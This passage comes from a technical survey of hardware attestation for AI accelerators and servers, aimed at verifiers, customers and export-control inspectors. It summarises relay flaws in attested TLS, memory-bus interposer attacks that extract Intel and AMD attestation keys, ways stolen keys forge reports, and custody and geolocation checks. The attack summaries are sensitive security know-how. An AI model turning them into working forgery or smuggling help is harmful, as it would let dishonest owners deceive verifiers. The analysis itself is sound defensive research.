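Under the security condition that Sardar tested, if the customer accepts a piece of evidence in a session with secret x, and the server produced it in a session with secret y, then x must equal y. If x and y can differ, an attacker can have one session with the customer and another with the genuine server.

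The strength of the condition depends on which secret x is. TLS first derives a shared Diffie–Hellman secret, then keys for the rest of the handshake, then keys for the application's data. A decryption key for model weights would be encrypted with the last of these. Evidence signed during the handshake can be bound at most to the handshake keys. At that point the server hasn't proved its identity, so the customer may have bound the evidence to a connection with an unknown party.

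Sardar reports that every existing system that attests during the handshake is vulnerable. A Meta AI system put only a random number from TLS into its evidence, so an attacker could forward the number to a genuine machine, as in the example with machines A and B. The security firm Trail of Bits had reviewed that system extensively, but without formal methods.

Cocos AI, a platform for confidential AI computing, used a nonce together with the server's public key. This is better, but it fails if anyone outside the protected machine has the matching private key. An operator may have installed the key from outside, or a software bug may have leaked it. An attacker with a copy of the key can get evidence from the genuine machine and then sign the handshake with it. Cocos AI's developers acknowledged the problem and published it as CVE-2026-33697, a high-severity vulnerability (Sardar gives scores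 of both 7.5 and 7.8 out of 10).

In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) considers both attacks less serious. Sakurai regards two machines as equally trustworthy if they run the same approved software, so a diversion does harm only when it leads to a machine that an attacker can physically open. Sakurai also argues that a relay against a well-designed system needs a leaked private key, and assumes that only a physical attack would leak one. On these assumptions, a certificate showing that a reputable organization manages the machine would address both attacks.

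The argument about diversion is reasonable for a model developer who wants the weights kept secret and doesn't mind which machine holds them. It doesn't work for an inspector asking about one particular machine, because an answer from an identical machine elsewhere makes the count wrong even if nobody has opened either one. The assumption about leaks is harder to accept because it excludes software bugs and keys installed from outside. Those are the cases that concern Sardar, and operators can hardly rule them out.

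Attestation after the handshake currently looks like the best choice, although the absence of known attacks is weaker evidence than a proof for a finished product. It also suits AI training, which can keep a connection open for weeks. A customer who wants to check the machine again during that time must either use attestation after the handshake or reconnect for every check. The IETF has set up a working group on attested TLS, and according to Sardar its charter is the first in the IETF's history to include formal analysis.

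### Tying the GPU's report to the processor's

A securely attested TLS connection ends at the virtual machine, which then has to pass the data to a GPU over a second connection, and that connection needs its own binding.

The system in *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* embeds the GPU's report, along with details of the machine, in the customizable field of the TDX report before the processor side signs it. Replacing the GPU's report would then invalidate the TDX report's signature, so an intruder on the network cannot combine a good processor report from one machine with a good GPU report from another.

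The outer signature shows that the virtual machine submitted this GPU report, but not that the GPU is in the same server. For that, the verifier has to trust that the measured software got the report from the GPU it uses. A more direct check would confirm that the same GPU key signed both the report and the SPDM handshake, though the GPU could still be anywhere. Neither method would have stopped Chuang and colleagues, because anyone who can forge the processor's report can include any GPU report and claim that any check succeeded.

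The same system requires all later attestation requests for a virtual machine to come from its original IP address. This makes it harder to copy the encrypted disk and start it on another machine, or to replay old messages from elsewhere. But an IP address doesn't identify hardware, so an owner who controls the original address can leave a small computer there to forward traffic to the new machine.

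*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) instead binds the virtual machine to a TPM on the same chassis to counter proxy attacks, in which an attacker presents valid attestations from several machines as if they came from one. The TDX report and the TPM each hold measurements of how the virtual machine started, and the verifier checks that they agree. Many virtual machines start from the same firmware, and the paper acknowledges that the firmware measurement alone isn't distinctive enough for strong binding.

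This design adds a second root of trust that the thief of an Intel key doesn't automatically control, but the customer has to trust the cloud provider to certify its TPMs honestly and keep attackers away from the chassis. The verifier would still need evidence that the GPU is in the same chassis. The prototype runs on Intel TDX servers in Google Cloud. AMD's SEV-SNP lacks the measurements of later start-up stages that the comparison needs. Speed matters less. Sakurai cites about 550 milliseconds for a signed answer from a physical TPM and 300 from a virtual one.

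### Keys that only components in one machine can derive

Two components can prove that they share a machine if both can derive the same secret from its hardware. *PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol based on this idea for Intel SGX, an older technology that protects a small part of a program, called an enclave, while the rest runs outside. A malicious program can use a genuine enclave and pass the enclave's attestation, so the protocol attests the surrounding program too.

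A background service on the machine measures the program, and a TPM signs a record of the software the machine started. A malicious program could forward the request to a clean machine and return that machine's evidence. To prevent this, the service has its own enclave. Two enclaves on the same machine, signed by the same developer, can derive the same key from the processor. The service's enclave encrypts the verifier's nonce with this key, and the program's enclave checks the result.

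Suppose the nonce is 4D7A. Machine A's key might turn it into 62D7 and machine B's key into F10A. If the program on A forwards the request to B, it gets back F10A. The enclave on A requires 62D7, so it does not send the evidence to the verifier.

Sasaki and colleagues used Tamarin to prove that the protocol resists relays, replays and forged evidence. The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The Linux kernel and the background service remain intact after start-up.
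- Nobody moves the TPM to another machine or resets it.
- The attestation of the enclave and the TLS connection are already secure. The model represents TLS as a secure channel and relies on earlier research for the enclave.

The assumption about the kernel is a large one if the attacker owns the machine. An owner with an altered kernel on A could ask A's enclave for 62D7 and get the TPM's signed record from B, and the enclave's check would apparently pass. The verifier could still catch this if it had a record of which TPM belonged in machine A. If it accepted any TPM from a pool of approved machines, it would be open to much the same substitution that Parno described.

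The protocol is also slow. A connection took a median of 1,301 milliseconds, about 470 times the 2.758 milliseconds for ordinary TLS. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the new protocol spent about 173 milliseconds making a certificate, while the ordinary connection used a ready-made one. An extra second or so would hardly matter at the start of a training run, but it would matter for short requests to a language model.

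PRA-TLS doesn't cover GPUs, and adapting it would take more than new software. Its two enclaves get their shared key from one processor, whereas a CPU and a GPU from different companies have no common secret in their silicon. A server manufacturer could install a shared secret during assembly, as SPDM's pre-shared-key mode allows. Somebody would then have to pair the parts again after each GPU replacement, and an attacker who extracted the secret from either part could impersonate that part to the other.

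### Combined attestation in current products

Combined attestation of processors and GPUs is already commercially available. According to Intel (2026), its attestation service can check a TDX virtual machine together with up to eight NVIDIA Hopper or Blackwell GPUs. The service verifies the processor's evidence and normally forwards the GPUs' evidence to NVIDIA. It then issues one signed token containing both results. The *C8s* design also includes GPU evidence in a machine's combined report, and works with both AMD's and Intel's protected virtual machines.

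Putting two results in one token doesn't bind the devices to each other. Intel's client collects the processor's and GPU's evidence independently, and Intel says the server containing the GPU can be "local or remote". Intel's sample policies check signatures, certificates, measurements, firmware versions and the GPU's nonce, but none checks that the processor and GPU are in the same machine. Sending the same nonce to both wouldn't prove that they are, because a processor in one building and a GPU in another can sign the same nonce.

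NVIDIA's instructions for installing its current confidential-computing attestation software require a GPU connected to a confidential virtual machine, but a remote verifier can't tell from the GPU's signature whether the installer followed them. The customer gets assurance only by checking that the processor's report is genuine and that the measured software includes an honest driver and attestation client. This may well be enough for a customer who trusts the processor, but it is not enough for an inspector whose adversary can open the server.

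Kostal and colleagues propose a field in the combined result that records whether all the components are provably bound to each other, as "true", "false" or "unknown". The field is optional, and the draft doesn't specify what a verifier must check before writing "true", so two verifiers could give the same value after different tests. Another field records the purpose of the GPU's report, which prevents anyone from presenting a report made for routine data center management as one made for a confidential workload.

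The draft also limits what a bound system may do. Adding a GPU to a running virtual machine invalidates the attestation result, so the operator must either prevent this or attest the whole system again. GPUs may not share confidential data directly over NVLink, which rules out the usual way of running a large model on several GPUs, at least in this version from May 2026.

Hardware support could eventually close much of the gap. An IETF draft (June 2026) describes how a third party verifies a device's evidence before a confidential virtual machine accepts the device. With TDISP, the processor's hardware would control which device the virtual machine was using, so trusted software could report the connection directly. Until servers support this, "unknown" seems the right value for Kostal and colleagues' field whenever a verifier has two valid reports but no evidence connecting them.

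## Forged attestation after a signing key is stolen

Every method of binding a GPU to a server relies on a processor's signed report, so it fails if somebody copies the key that signs that report. The GPU's own report is equally unreliable if somebody copies the GPU's key. Suppose a thief has copied an H100's attestation key onto a laptop, and a verifier sends the nonce 9B4E. The laptop puts 9B4E into a report, fills in the measurements that NVIDIA publishes for approved firmware, and signs it with the copied key. The verifier receives a fresh nonce, measurements that match the reference values, a valid signature, and the real chip's certificates, which lead to NVIDIA's root.

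A stronger signature algorithm wouldn't help, because someone who has the key can still produce valid signatures. Only the revocation query could still expose the forgery, and NVIDIA can't revoke a key until it learns of the theft.

The TEE.fail researchers used a key taken from an Intel processor to sign a TDX report full of nonsensical measurements. The report passed at Intel's highest rating, "UpToDate", according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual. The rating covers the platform and its security updates, but customers have to compare the measurements with the values they expect. A customer who did so would have rejected this report, but the researchers could just as easily have copied the correct values into it.

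### Three attacks through the memory modules

Anyone who opens a server's case can unplug its memory modules, which hold most of the processor's data. In confidential computing, the processor encrypts protected data before sending it to these modules. Two groups of researchers showed in 2025 that this encryption doesn't stop an attacker who can fit a small circuit board, called an interposer, between the processor and a module.

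| Attack | Target | Physical access | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX on servers with DDR4 memory | An interposer that reads memory traffic | Under $1,000, less than 45 minutes | The machine's SGX attestation key, and forged reports that Intel's verification software accepted |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP on servers with DDR4 memory | An interposer that also redirects traffic | Under €50 | Access to SGX's protected memory, and a genuine AMD signature on a report that hid a backdoor |
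| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, on servers with newer DDR5 memory | An interposer that reads memory traffic | Under $1,000, about 15 minutes | The Intel key that certifies a machine's attestation keys, and other private keys from inside an AMD confidential virtual machine |

WireTap and TEE.fail came from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, and Battering RAM came from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham. WireTap used a forged report to join the test version of Secret Network, a blockchain designed for private computation, and obtained a secret reserved for approved machines.

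Of the three attacks, TEE.fail did the most damage to confidence in current products. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* reports that the other two worked only on DDR4, while TEE.fail reached the latest Intel and AMD confidential virtual machines. Chuang and colleagues extracted their Intel key from a machine rated "UpToDate", which means it was not missing any updates. That key ranks one level above the one WireTap extracted. With it, the team could create new attestation keys on any computer and certify them as belonging to the original machine, so replacing that machine's current attestation key would not have stopped them.

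Many people had considered such attacks too expensive to worry about. The usual estimate was about $170,000, which Chuang and colleagues trace to a 2020 study by Lee, Jung and colleagues, *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*. The 2020 attack inferred secrets from the pattern of unencrypted memory addresses a protected program used, without decrypting anything. Five years later, second-hand equipment costing less than a hundredth as much was enough to steal an attestation key.

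On AMD hardware, TEE.fail extracted signing keys belonging to ordinary encryption software inside a confidential virtual machine, not the key that signs AMD's attestation reports. Battering RAM produced a false report without extracting the attestation key. While a modified virtual machine was starting, it gave the security processor an old, valid measurement of a clean one, which the processor signed. A verifier would have accepted the resulting report.

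### Encryption that repeats itself

All three attacks exploit gaps in how server processors encrypt memory. The encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value. If a zero at some address encrypts to 7F2C, an observer who sees 7F2C there again knows that the value is again zero, without having broken the encryption. Such repeats can reveal a key if the program's memory traffic depends on that key.

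The encryption also lacks integrity and freshness protection, according to Keysight's *DRAM Interposer Attacks on Confidential Computing*. It has no tag for detecting changed or moved data and no counter for detecting old data, so if an attacker puts back an older encrypted value, the processor decrypts and uses it. The H100's link to its driver has both protections.

Intel's earlier version of SGX, for personal computers, also had these protections. Chuang and colleagues say Intel dropped them on servers to raise the amount of encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. If every 64-byte block needed an 8-byte tag, the tags for a terabyte of data would take 125 GB, and the processor would have to fetch and check them at hundreds of gigabytes per second.

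Intel offers an optional memory integrity mode on its fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors, and recommends it against attacks that redirect memory, such as Battering RAM. Intel doesn't recommend it against attacks that only read memory, and the mode wouldn't stop them because it only detects changes. Stopping them requires encryption that produces a different result each time the same data is written. Intel has told the TEE.fail researchers that it can't change the encryption in existing processors with an update, so those processors will remain vulnerable.

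### Out of scope

Neither manufacturer treats these attacks as flaws in its product. Intel says its memory encryption was never meant to provide integrity or replay protection against physical attackers, and cites a paper it published in 2021 that says the same. It doesn't plan to issue a CVE (an entry in the public list of vulnerabilities) for WireTap or Battering RAM. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations for TEE.fail because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP.

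Chuang and colleagues reply that many customers use attestation because they don't trust the operator. Some blockchain networks admit any machine that presents a valid report, wherever it is. BuilderNet, part of the Ethereum system, uses TDX this way to process millions of dollars' worth of transactions a month. A dishonest operator with a stolen key could read BuilderNet's configuration secrets and trade ahead of its users undetected.

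The manufacturers' position is consistent and suits a guarded data center, where an outsider would have to bring equipment past the guards, attach it to a live server and collect the results, probably with several people's knowledge. But an "UpToDate" rating doesn't show whether the machine is in such a data center or in somebody's garage, and a customer has to read Intel's technical papers to learn how much security depends on the building. The networks seem to have accepted this limitation. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, every network that published a response either already restricted who could run a machine or began to.

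An export-control or treaty inspector can't adopt the manufacturers' assumption, since the owner of the building is the suspect.

### A key stolen with software alone

AMD's SEV-SNP uses firmware updates to defend against key theft. The processor derives its attestation key from a fused secret and the firmware's version number by applying a one-way function repeatedly, with fewer repetitions for newer versions. An attacker who steals the key for one version therefore can't use it to compute the key for a newer version, because that would require reversing the function.

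| Firmware version | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | 412 | 254 | 708 | 770 |

An intruder who breaks into version 3 learns 708 and can square it to get 770, but can't work back to 254. Once the owner installs version 4, a verifier that requires version 4 rejects anything the intruder signs. An intruder who learns 412 can compute the secret for every version, including those AMD hasn't released yet.

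Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the equivalent of 412 from EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD processors with SEV-SNP. The attack requires full control of the host's software and the ability to install old firmware, but it doesn't require opening the case. A dishonest cloud operator has that access, and AMD designed SEV-SNP to resist such operators. The attack was possible because the chip's permanent boot code has a flaw that AMD can't repair, and because AMD had protected the secret fuses against reading but not against writing. The boot code also contains a key that is identical in every Milan chip, so anyone who extracts it from one chip can use it against all the others.

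AMD replied in April 2026 that it saw no need for action, because the attack starts from a flaw it had already disclosed. That reason is unconvincing, since the attack defeats AMD's fix for that flaw. AMD had raised the version number so that customers could reject reports from vulnerable firmware, but an attacker with the fused secret can sign as the newest version. Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on Milan, and found that later generations have an extra firmware check that blocks the attack's first step. They don't establish whether the fuses on those chips have the same weakness.

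Another team had already obtained the secret in 2021 from AMD processors up to the Milan generation. They disturbed the supply voltage during start-up, which made the security processor accept firmware that AMD hadn't signed. That attack required opening the server, so AMD could place it out of scope.

### How much of this applies to accelerators

The memory-bus attacks don't transfer directly to the H100, because its memory is inside the same package as the GPU and there is no module to unplug. Gu and colleagues explain that code and data have to be unencrypted in the GPU's memory while the GPU works on them, so an attacker who reached the wires inside the package could read both. They describe opening the package and probing it as technically difficult and likely to destroy the chip, and NVIDIA's threat model excludes such attacks.

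Gu and colleagues list other attacks on NVIDIA GPUs, which use leaks through electromagnetic emissions and cache timing, weak isolation between users who share a GPU, and code injection. These attacks typically assume the attacker already has direct access to the GPU alongside the victim. They threaten the victim's data and programs, but none of those listed recovers the identity key.

Nobody seems to have published an extraction of the device identity key from an NVIDIA data-center GPU. There also seem to be no public results from voltage-fault attacks on the H100's boot code, power measurements during signing, or attempts to read its fuses under a microscope. The same goes for Google's TPUs and AMD's Instinct accelerators. This might be because the chips are hard to break, or because few people with the right laboratory have been willing to destroy chips worth tens of thousands of dollars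 each. According to *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), NVIDIA has encrypted firmware since its T4 GPU to make it difficult for attackers to look for vulnerabilities, which must also hinder independent researchers.

Accelerators probably have flaws comparable to those found in CPUs. AMD's security processor, like the H100's, is a small processor with permanent boot code and a fused secret, and researchers have defeated it with both voltage faults and software. According to heise online's *Intel encryption technology SGX*, the researcher Mark Ermolov read the fused root key for SGX out of a low-cost Intel Celeron processor, though Intel answered that the model was discontinued and that Ermolov had physical access. Intel encrypts the secrets in its fuses so that someone who reads the fuses directly still can't use them, but Positive Technologies' *Last barrier destroyed,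 or compromise of Fuse Encryption Key* reports that researchers obtained the key for that encryption too.

A thief who wants a customer's model weights may not need the GPU's key, since a forged processor report and a borrowed GPU report can be enough. A stolen Intel key is less useful against an inspector who is counting GPUs, because it can't be used to forge a missing H100's report. To produce that report, the owner would need either access to that particular GPU or its key.

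### One key per chip or one key for all

Manufacturers limit the damage from a theft by giving each chip its own key. Suppose a company has 100,000 accelerators, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of losing its key to a thief. With separate keys, the company should expect to lose one identity a year. With the same key in every chip, one theft exposes them all. The chance of getting through the year without any theft is

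(1 − 1/100,000)^100,000 ≈ 37%

so the company has a 63% chance of losing all 100,000 identities.

| | Separate keys | One shared key |
|---|---|---|
| Identities exposed by one theft | 1 | 100,000 |
| Average number exposed per year | 1 | About 63,000 |
| Other chips disabled by revoking the stolen key | 0 | 99,999 |
| Chips a thief must break into to impersonate 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |

The most important practical difference between per-chip and shared keys may be how quickly a manufacturer can revoke them. It can revoke one chip's certificate within hours of learning about a theft. If revoking a shared key would also stop 99,999 uncompromised machines, the manufacturer will be tempted to wait for more evidence, and the thief can keep using the key in the meantime.

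Separate keys help less when extraction is quick. At 15 minutes per key, the time reported for TEE.fail, one person could extract 1,000 keys in 250 hours, or about six working weeks. If a laboratory needed a week per GPU and destroyed half the GPUs without getting a key, extracting 1,000 keys would take 2,000 GPUs and 38 years of work. Nobody outside the manufacturers can say which estimate is closer for today's accelerators.

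The thief may also need only one key. As Keysight notes, a leaked Intel key compromises the identity of a single processor, but a verifier can't tell that a thief made the signature. A server that sends weights to any genuine H100 would send them to a thousand laptops using the same stolen identity. Separate keys limit the damage only if the server checks which chip is answering. Chuang and colleagues suggest that customers approve individual processors they know are in secure buildings, which would make a key stolen anywhere else useless. Customers would then need evidence of who holds each chip and where.

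A system also loses the benefit of separate keys if it gives every machine the same secret. Secret Network protects users' data with a master key shared by all its validating machines. Chuang and colleagues obtained that key by attacking one machine and could then decrypt data from the whole network, without needing the processor's attestation key. A model developer who encrypts the same weights for 100,000 GPUs has a similar problem, because a thief only has to compromise the least protected machine.

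If a manufacturer kept copies of the private keys it puts into chips, one break-in would be as bad as the theft of a shared key. The Ritual engineer suspects that Intel and AMD keep the root secrets of the processors they ship, and that a government could order them to hand these over, but acknowledges that this is speculation. A chip that generates its own key avoids the risk of stolen copies.

### Getting a new key after a theft

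The owner's recovery options depend on which key the thief copied. On the H100, changing the firmware produces a new attestation key, so a thief who has only the old one can impersonate only the old firmware, which verifiers can refuse. The device identity key is permanent, and a thief who has it could certify a home-made attestation key for any firmware. No update would help, so NVIDIA would have to revoke the chip's identity, which would also end the chip's use for confidential work.

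Intel's server processors are more flexible because a factory reset of SGX gives the machine a new platform identifier, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. Verifiers that accept only the new identifier will reject reports made under the old identity, but they need an up-to-date list of identifiers from the machine's operator. When the post appeared, Intel had specified a signed format for such lists but hadn't released the tools, and no equivalent had been announced for AMD.

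Replacing a stolen signing key helps against a thief who no longer has access to the accelerator, such as an intruder who spent 15 minutes in a data center and would have to get in again to extract the new key. But a dishonest owner still has the accelerator and can repeat the extraction, presumably faster the second time.

Shen and Qin consider making AMD's derivation more like DICE, so that the key depends on the firmware's contents as well as its version number. Malicious firmware with a falsely high version number would then get a key that AMD had never certified. But each release would need its own certificate, even if two releases had the same version number, and AMD would lose a feature that lets newer firmware prove compatibility with older versions. The change also wouldn't protect against the other method Shen and Qin found, which recovers the fused secret itself. Preventing that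 attack requires hardware that blocks writing to the fuses.

### How long a stolen key stays useful

A stolen key works until somebody notices the theft, the manufacturer decides to revoke the key, and verifiers receive the revocation. Cached revocation responses can delay the last step by a day, and the first two steps can take much longer. A thief has good reason to leave the original chip working, so its owner may never know about the theft.

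Even when researchers report a weakness, customers may not hear about it for months. Shen and Qin told AMD how they had broken into the Milan security processor on January 6, 2026, and AMD asked them to keep it confidential until May 12. An embargo gives a manufacturer time to prepare fixes, but anyone who had found the weakness independently could have exploited it during those 126 days. AMD can hardly revoke every Milan processor, because most of them belong to honest operators. A cautious customer can instead reject that generation in its own acceptance policy.

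Someone who steals a signing key can put any date in a report, so the dates inside reports signed with that key are no longer reliable. A verifier that recorded when each report arrived can still trust the ones it received before the theft, if it can establish when the theft happened.

### One identity in two places

A verifier can sometimes detect a copied key by noticing two simultaneous sessions from one chip identity. Suppose the real H100 and a thief's laptop each hold a one-hour session at a random time every day. The sessions overlap if they start within an hour of each other, which has about an 8% chance (2 in 24) of happening on any given day. Over 30 days, the chance of at least one overlap is 93%.

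Looking for duplicates works only if both sessions reach the same verifier, or verifiers that share their records. NVIDIA's remote service collects each GPU's identity, so it could look for duplicates among its users. Customers who verify locally would each see one normal-looking chip. No accelerator manufacturer seems to have said publicly whether it looks for duplicates or has ever found one. Sharing records would improve detection but would also reveal which customers use which chips and when.

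Different addresses alone are weak evidence of a stolen key, since an honest owner may move a chip or change networks. The number of sessions is better evidence. If one GPU identity is used to request weights for 40 separate machines, the key server's operator has reason to suspect theft without knowing where the machines are.

A changing secret could expose a copied key even if the thief and the real chip never connected at the same time. At each check, the server would send the chip a random number to store and return at the next one. Suppose the chip holds 58, and a thief has copied both the key and the 58. If the thief checks in first, the server replaces 58 with 91. When the real chip then returns 58, the number doesn't match and the server raises an alarm. The server would then have to suspend the identity until somebody inspected the chip. The chip would need protected storage that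 it could rewrite at each check, which fuses don't provide.

None of this catches an owner who installs the key in a cheap computer at the declared site and moves the GPU elsewhere, where it never attests again. An inspector can catch this only by requesting something the cheap computer can't produce, such as the result of a long calculation within a strict time limit, or by going to look at the chip.

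### Enclosures that destroy the key

Tamper resistance can mean several things. A seal shows an inspector that somebody has opened a case, a thick coating makes the case slower to open, and a tamper-responding enclosure detects the attempt and erases the secret. Banks and certificate authorities protect signing keys in small devices of this last kind, typically surrounded by a mesh of fine wires. Cutting or bridging a wire triggers the erasure.

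An AI server is much harder to enclose. It gives off kilowatts of heat, and its coolant, power and network connections each need an opening in the barrier. Technicians also have to replace failed parts. If a vibration or power cut could trigger the mesh, an operator might lose a rack of working GPUs to a false alarm. Baker and colleagues list tamper-proof server enclosures and on-chip tamper-proofing among the research problems that remain before states could rely on these methods.

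The enclosure also has to hold a secret it can erase. Fused bits don't suit this, because they remain when the power is off. A key in battery-powered memory disappears if the enclosure disconnects the battery, but also if the battery dies. With a PUF, there is no key to find when the power is off, and probing may disturb the silicon enough to make the key unrecoverable. The Trustless TEE Initiative, an open-hardware project, has a four-year programme to build a signing chip on this principle.

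Better memory encryption would close the cheapest known route to the CPU's keys. It would have to produce different ciphertext each time the same data is written, detect changes, and reject old data, across a terabyte of memory. Chuang and colleagues say that combining these properties at that scale needs more research. The encryption would also require new processors. Until such processors are available, a verifier should treat a report from an Intel or AMD server as evidence about its software only if the verifier also has reason to trust everyone who can open the server's case.

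## Proving who holds a chip and where it is

An attacker must get into the server room to fit an interposer, but attestation reports don't show how secure that room is. After TEE.fail and the other physical attacks of 2025, designers of attestation systems also began to look for evidence of custody, meaning who controls physical access to the machine.

This evidence is often hardest to get for the people with the most at stake. Rezabek and colleagues give the example of an AI company that runs its service in confidential virtual machines on a reputable cloud. The company knows which cloud it rents from, but its customers have no cryptographic way to check, so they can't judge how likely a physical attack is.

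Custody and location are separate questions. A model developer may not care which country a well-guarded server is in, but an export-control inspector needs to know.

### Certificates from the owner

A simple way to prove custody is for the organization that guards a server to sign a statement about it. Sakurai proposed a design of this kind, TEE Anchor, in September 2026. Each processor has a unique identifier, which appears in its signed report or in the manufacturer's certificate. The organization checks that evidence and copies the identifier into its own signed certificate. A verifier performs ordinary attestation, then checks that the identifier in the evidence matches one the organization has signed.

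Suppose a bank registers a server by signing and publishing a certificate that contains its processor's identifier, 71B2. An attacker has extracted the signing key from a different server at home, whose identifier is C40D. The attacker can forge any measurements with that key, but Intel's certificate ties it to C40D, which the bank never signed. The bank's certificate doesn't help the attacker, because it contains 71B2. The attacker would need a key from a server inside the bank's building, where guards are supposed to prevent physical attacks.

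TEE Anchor works less well against relay attacks if the approved organization is a public cloud. An attacker can rent a registered server there and forward its reports. The identifier will match, so the verifier still has to bind the report to the connection.

Sakurai chose the processor's identifier because attestation keys change with every security update, and each change would require a new certificate. An organization that sells or loses a server can revoke its certificate without waiting for Intel or AMD to act. In tests of a prototype, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds on Intel machines. This added 36% to the time for a local TDX check, but only 4.5% when a remote Microsoft service did the ordinary verification.

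A certificate of ownership can quickly go out of date. If thieves steal a registered server, its certificate stays valid until the organization notices and revokes it. A dishonest dealer could also extract a server's key before selling the server to the organization, then wait for the organization to register it. Sakurai suggests resetting an Intel server's keys on delivery, but leaves for future work identifiers that change with a reset. If the identifier stays the same, the dealer's old key could still match the organization's certificate.

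Intel has a very similar scheme called Platform Ownership Endorsements. The owner signs a different identifier, the Platform Instance ID, and the verifier checks that Intel's certificate for the machine contains the same value. According to Sakurai, Intel already distributes the scheme with its attestation software, and any owner should be able to use it, but it works only with SGX and TDX.

AMD's version doesn't need a second certificate. AMD manages a secret seed for each registered cloud provider and uses it to derive a signing key, the Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK). The provider requests a VLEK for a particular machine and installs it, and the firmware then signs reports with it instead of the chip's own key. AMD's certificate for the VLEK names the provider. Sakurai reads AMD's documentation as limiting VLEKs to cloud providers, so a bank with its own servers probably can't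 use one. A thief who stole a provider's seed could presumably derive keys in that provider's name.

### Evidence from the chassis

In Data Center Execution Assurance, the TPM-based design by Rezabek and colleagues, the cloud provider certifies the TPM's main key. To pass off a home server as a cloud server, an attacker would need a certified TPM whose start-up records match the TDX report.

The attacker may control the hypervisor, especially if the customer rents a whole physical server. In that case, the design uses an Intel feature that measures the hypervisor as it starts and stores the result in the physical TPM. The key that signs for the virtual machine's TPM is available only if those measurements are correct, so an altered hypervisor can't use it. Rezabek and colleagues proved that the protocol protects the link between the virtual machine and its location even if all the host's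 software is malicious.

The proof doesn't cover a cloud provider that attacks its own servers. Rezabek and colleagues assume that providers won't do this, because they would lose more in reputation and revenue than they could gain. That reasoning is weak when the verifier is a treaty inspector, because the provider may belong to the state under inspection or take orders from it.

| Scheme | Who signs | What they sign | What an attacker needs | Covers GPUs? |
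|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEE Anchor | Any organization that runs servers | The processor's identifier | A registered server, or its stolen key | No; Intel, AMD and Arm processors |
| Platform Ownership Endorsements | The owner | Intel's Platform Instance ID | A registered server, or its stolen key | No; Intel processors |
| VLEK | AMD | A signing key issued to a named cloud provider | A server with that provider's VLEK, or the stolen VLEK | No; AMD processors |
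| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud provider, for the TPM; Intel, for the processor | The TPM's main key; the processor's certificate | A certified TPM with start-up records that match the TDX report | Not established; the prototype uses Intel TDX |

An organization could extend the TEE Anchor method to an H100 by signing a certificate for the GPU's device identity key. But removing a GPU is much easier than breaking into a building unnoticed, and the GPU would keep its identity and certificate after removal. So the organization would have to check regularly that each GPU was still in its server.

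The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organizations, jointly keeps a signed register that links processor identifiers to physical locations. The evidence for an entry can include a visit by members or a tamper-evident radio tag, and a majority of members must approve each addition. Sakurai objects that this is more expensive than a certificate that any company can issue itself. The expense may be worthwhile for states that distrust one another, because no owner can register a machine alone.

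### Locating a chip by signal delay

A satellite receiver seems the obvious way to locate a chip, but GPS signals are too weak to get through a data center's walls and are easy to fake, according to Transformer. The leading alternative measures how quickly the chip answers a message. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a nonce. The chip signs it and sends the signature back. Since no signal can arrive before it has covered the distance, a fast reply shows that the chip is close:

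distance ≤ speed in fibre × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose an exporter declares that a chip is in Kuala Lumpur, and a landmark in Singapore gets the chip's signed answer after a round trip of 9 milliseconds. Since light covers about 200 kilometres of fibre per millisecond, the chip is at most 200 × 9 ÷ 2 = 900 kilometres from Singapore.

| Place | Approximate distance from Singapore | Shortest possible round trip in fibre |
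|---|---|---|
| Kuala Lumpur | 310 km | 3.1 ms |
| Southern tip of Hainan, China | 1,980 km | 19.8 ms |
| Shenzhen, China | 2,600 km | 26 ms |

The answer rules out China, but it doesn't show that the chip is in Kuala Lumpur. A circle with a radius of 900 kilometres around Singapore also contains the rest of peninsular Malaysia and most of Sumatra. More landmarks can narrow the area, because the chip must lie inside the circle around each one. Tim Fist, of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that the method would give a general, country-level location. Fist said even that would help the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), because the agency doesn't know which exported chips to investigate first.

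A slow answer proves little about where a chip is, because indirect fibre routes and network queues also add delay. If the same chip took 30 milliseconds to answer, the limit on its distance would be 3,000 kilometres, which includes Shenzhen, even though the chip hadn't moved. Every valid answer sets a true upper limit, so the landmark can repeat the test and keep the fastest result, even if one answer takes 9 milliseconds and a hundred others take 30.

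The owner can easily add delay, but this only makes the chip seem further away. To make a chip in Shenzhen seem closer, a smuggler would need its answers to travel faster than the cable allows. Added delay helps a cheat only if the verifier treats 30 milliseconds as an estimate of 3,000 kilometres and combines several such estimates into a position. The owner could then shift that position by delaying the answers to some landmarks. The verifier should therefore use each delay only as an upper limit on distance.

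The distance limit could be too small for two reasons. First, the signal may take a faster route than fibre. Radio signals travel through the air at nearly 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a cautious verifier would use the speed of light in a vacuum. This gives a limit of 1,350 kilometres for the 9-millisecond answer, which still excludes China. Second, the verifier may subtract an allowance for signing time. An owner can exploit this much like a slow fingerprinting program, because signing 2 milliseconds faster than the verifier assumes allows the chip to be 200 kilometres beyond the limit. It is safer to subtract nothing and place the landmarks close enough for the looser limit to be useful.

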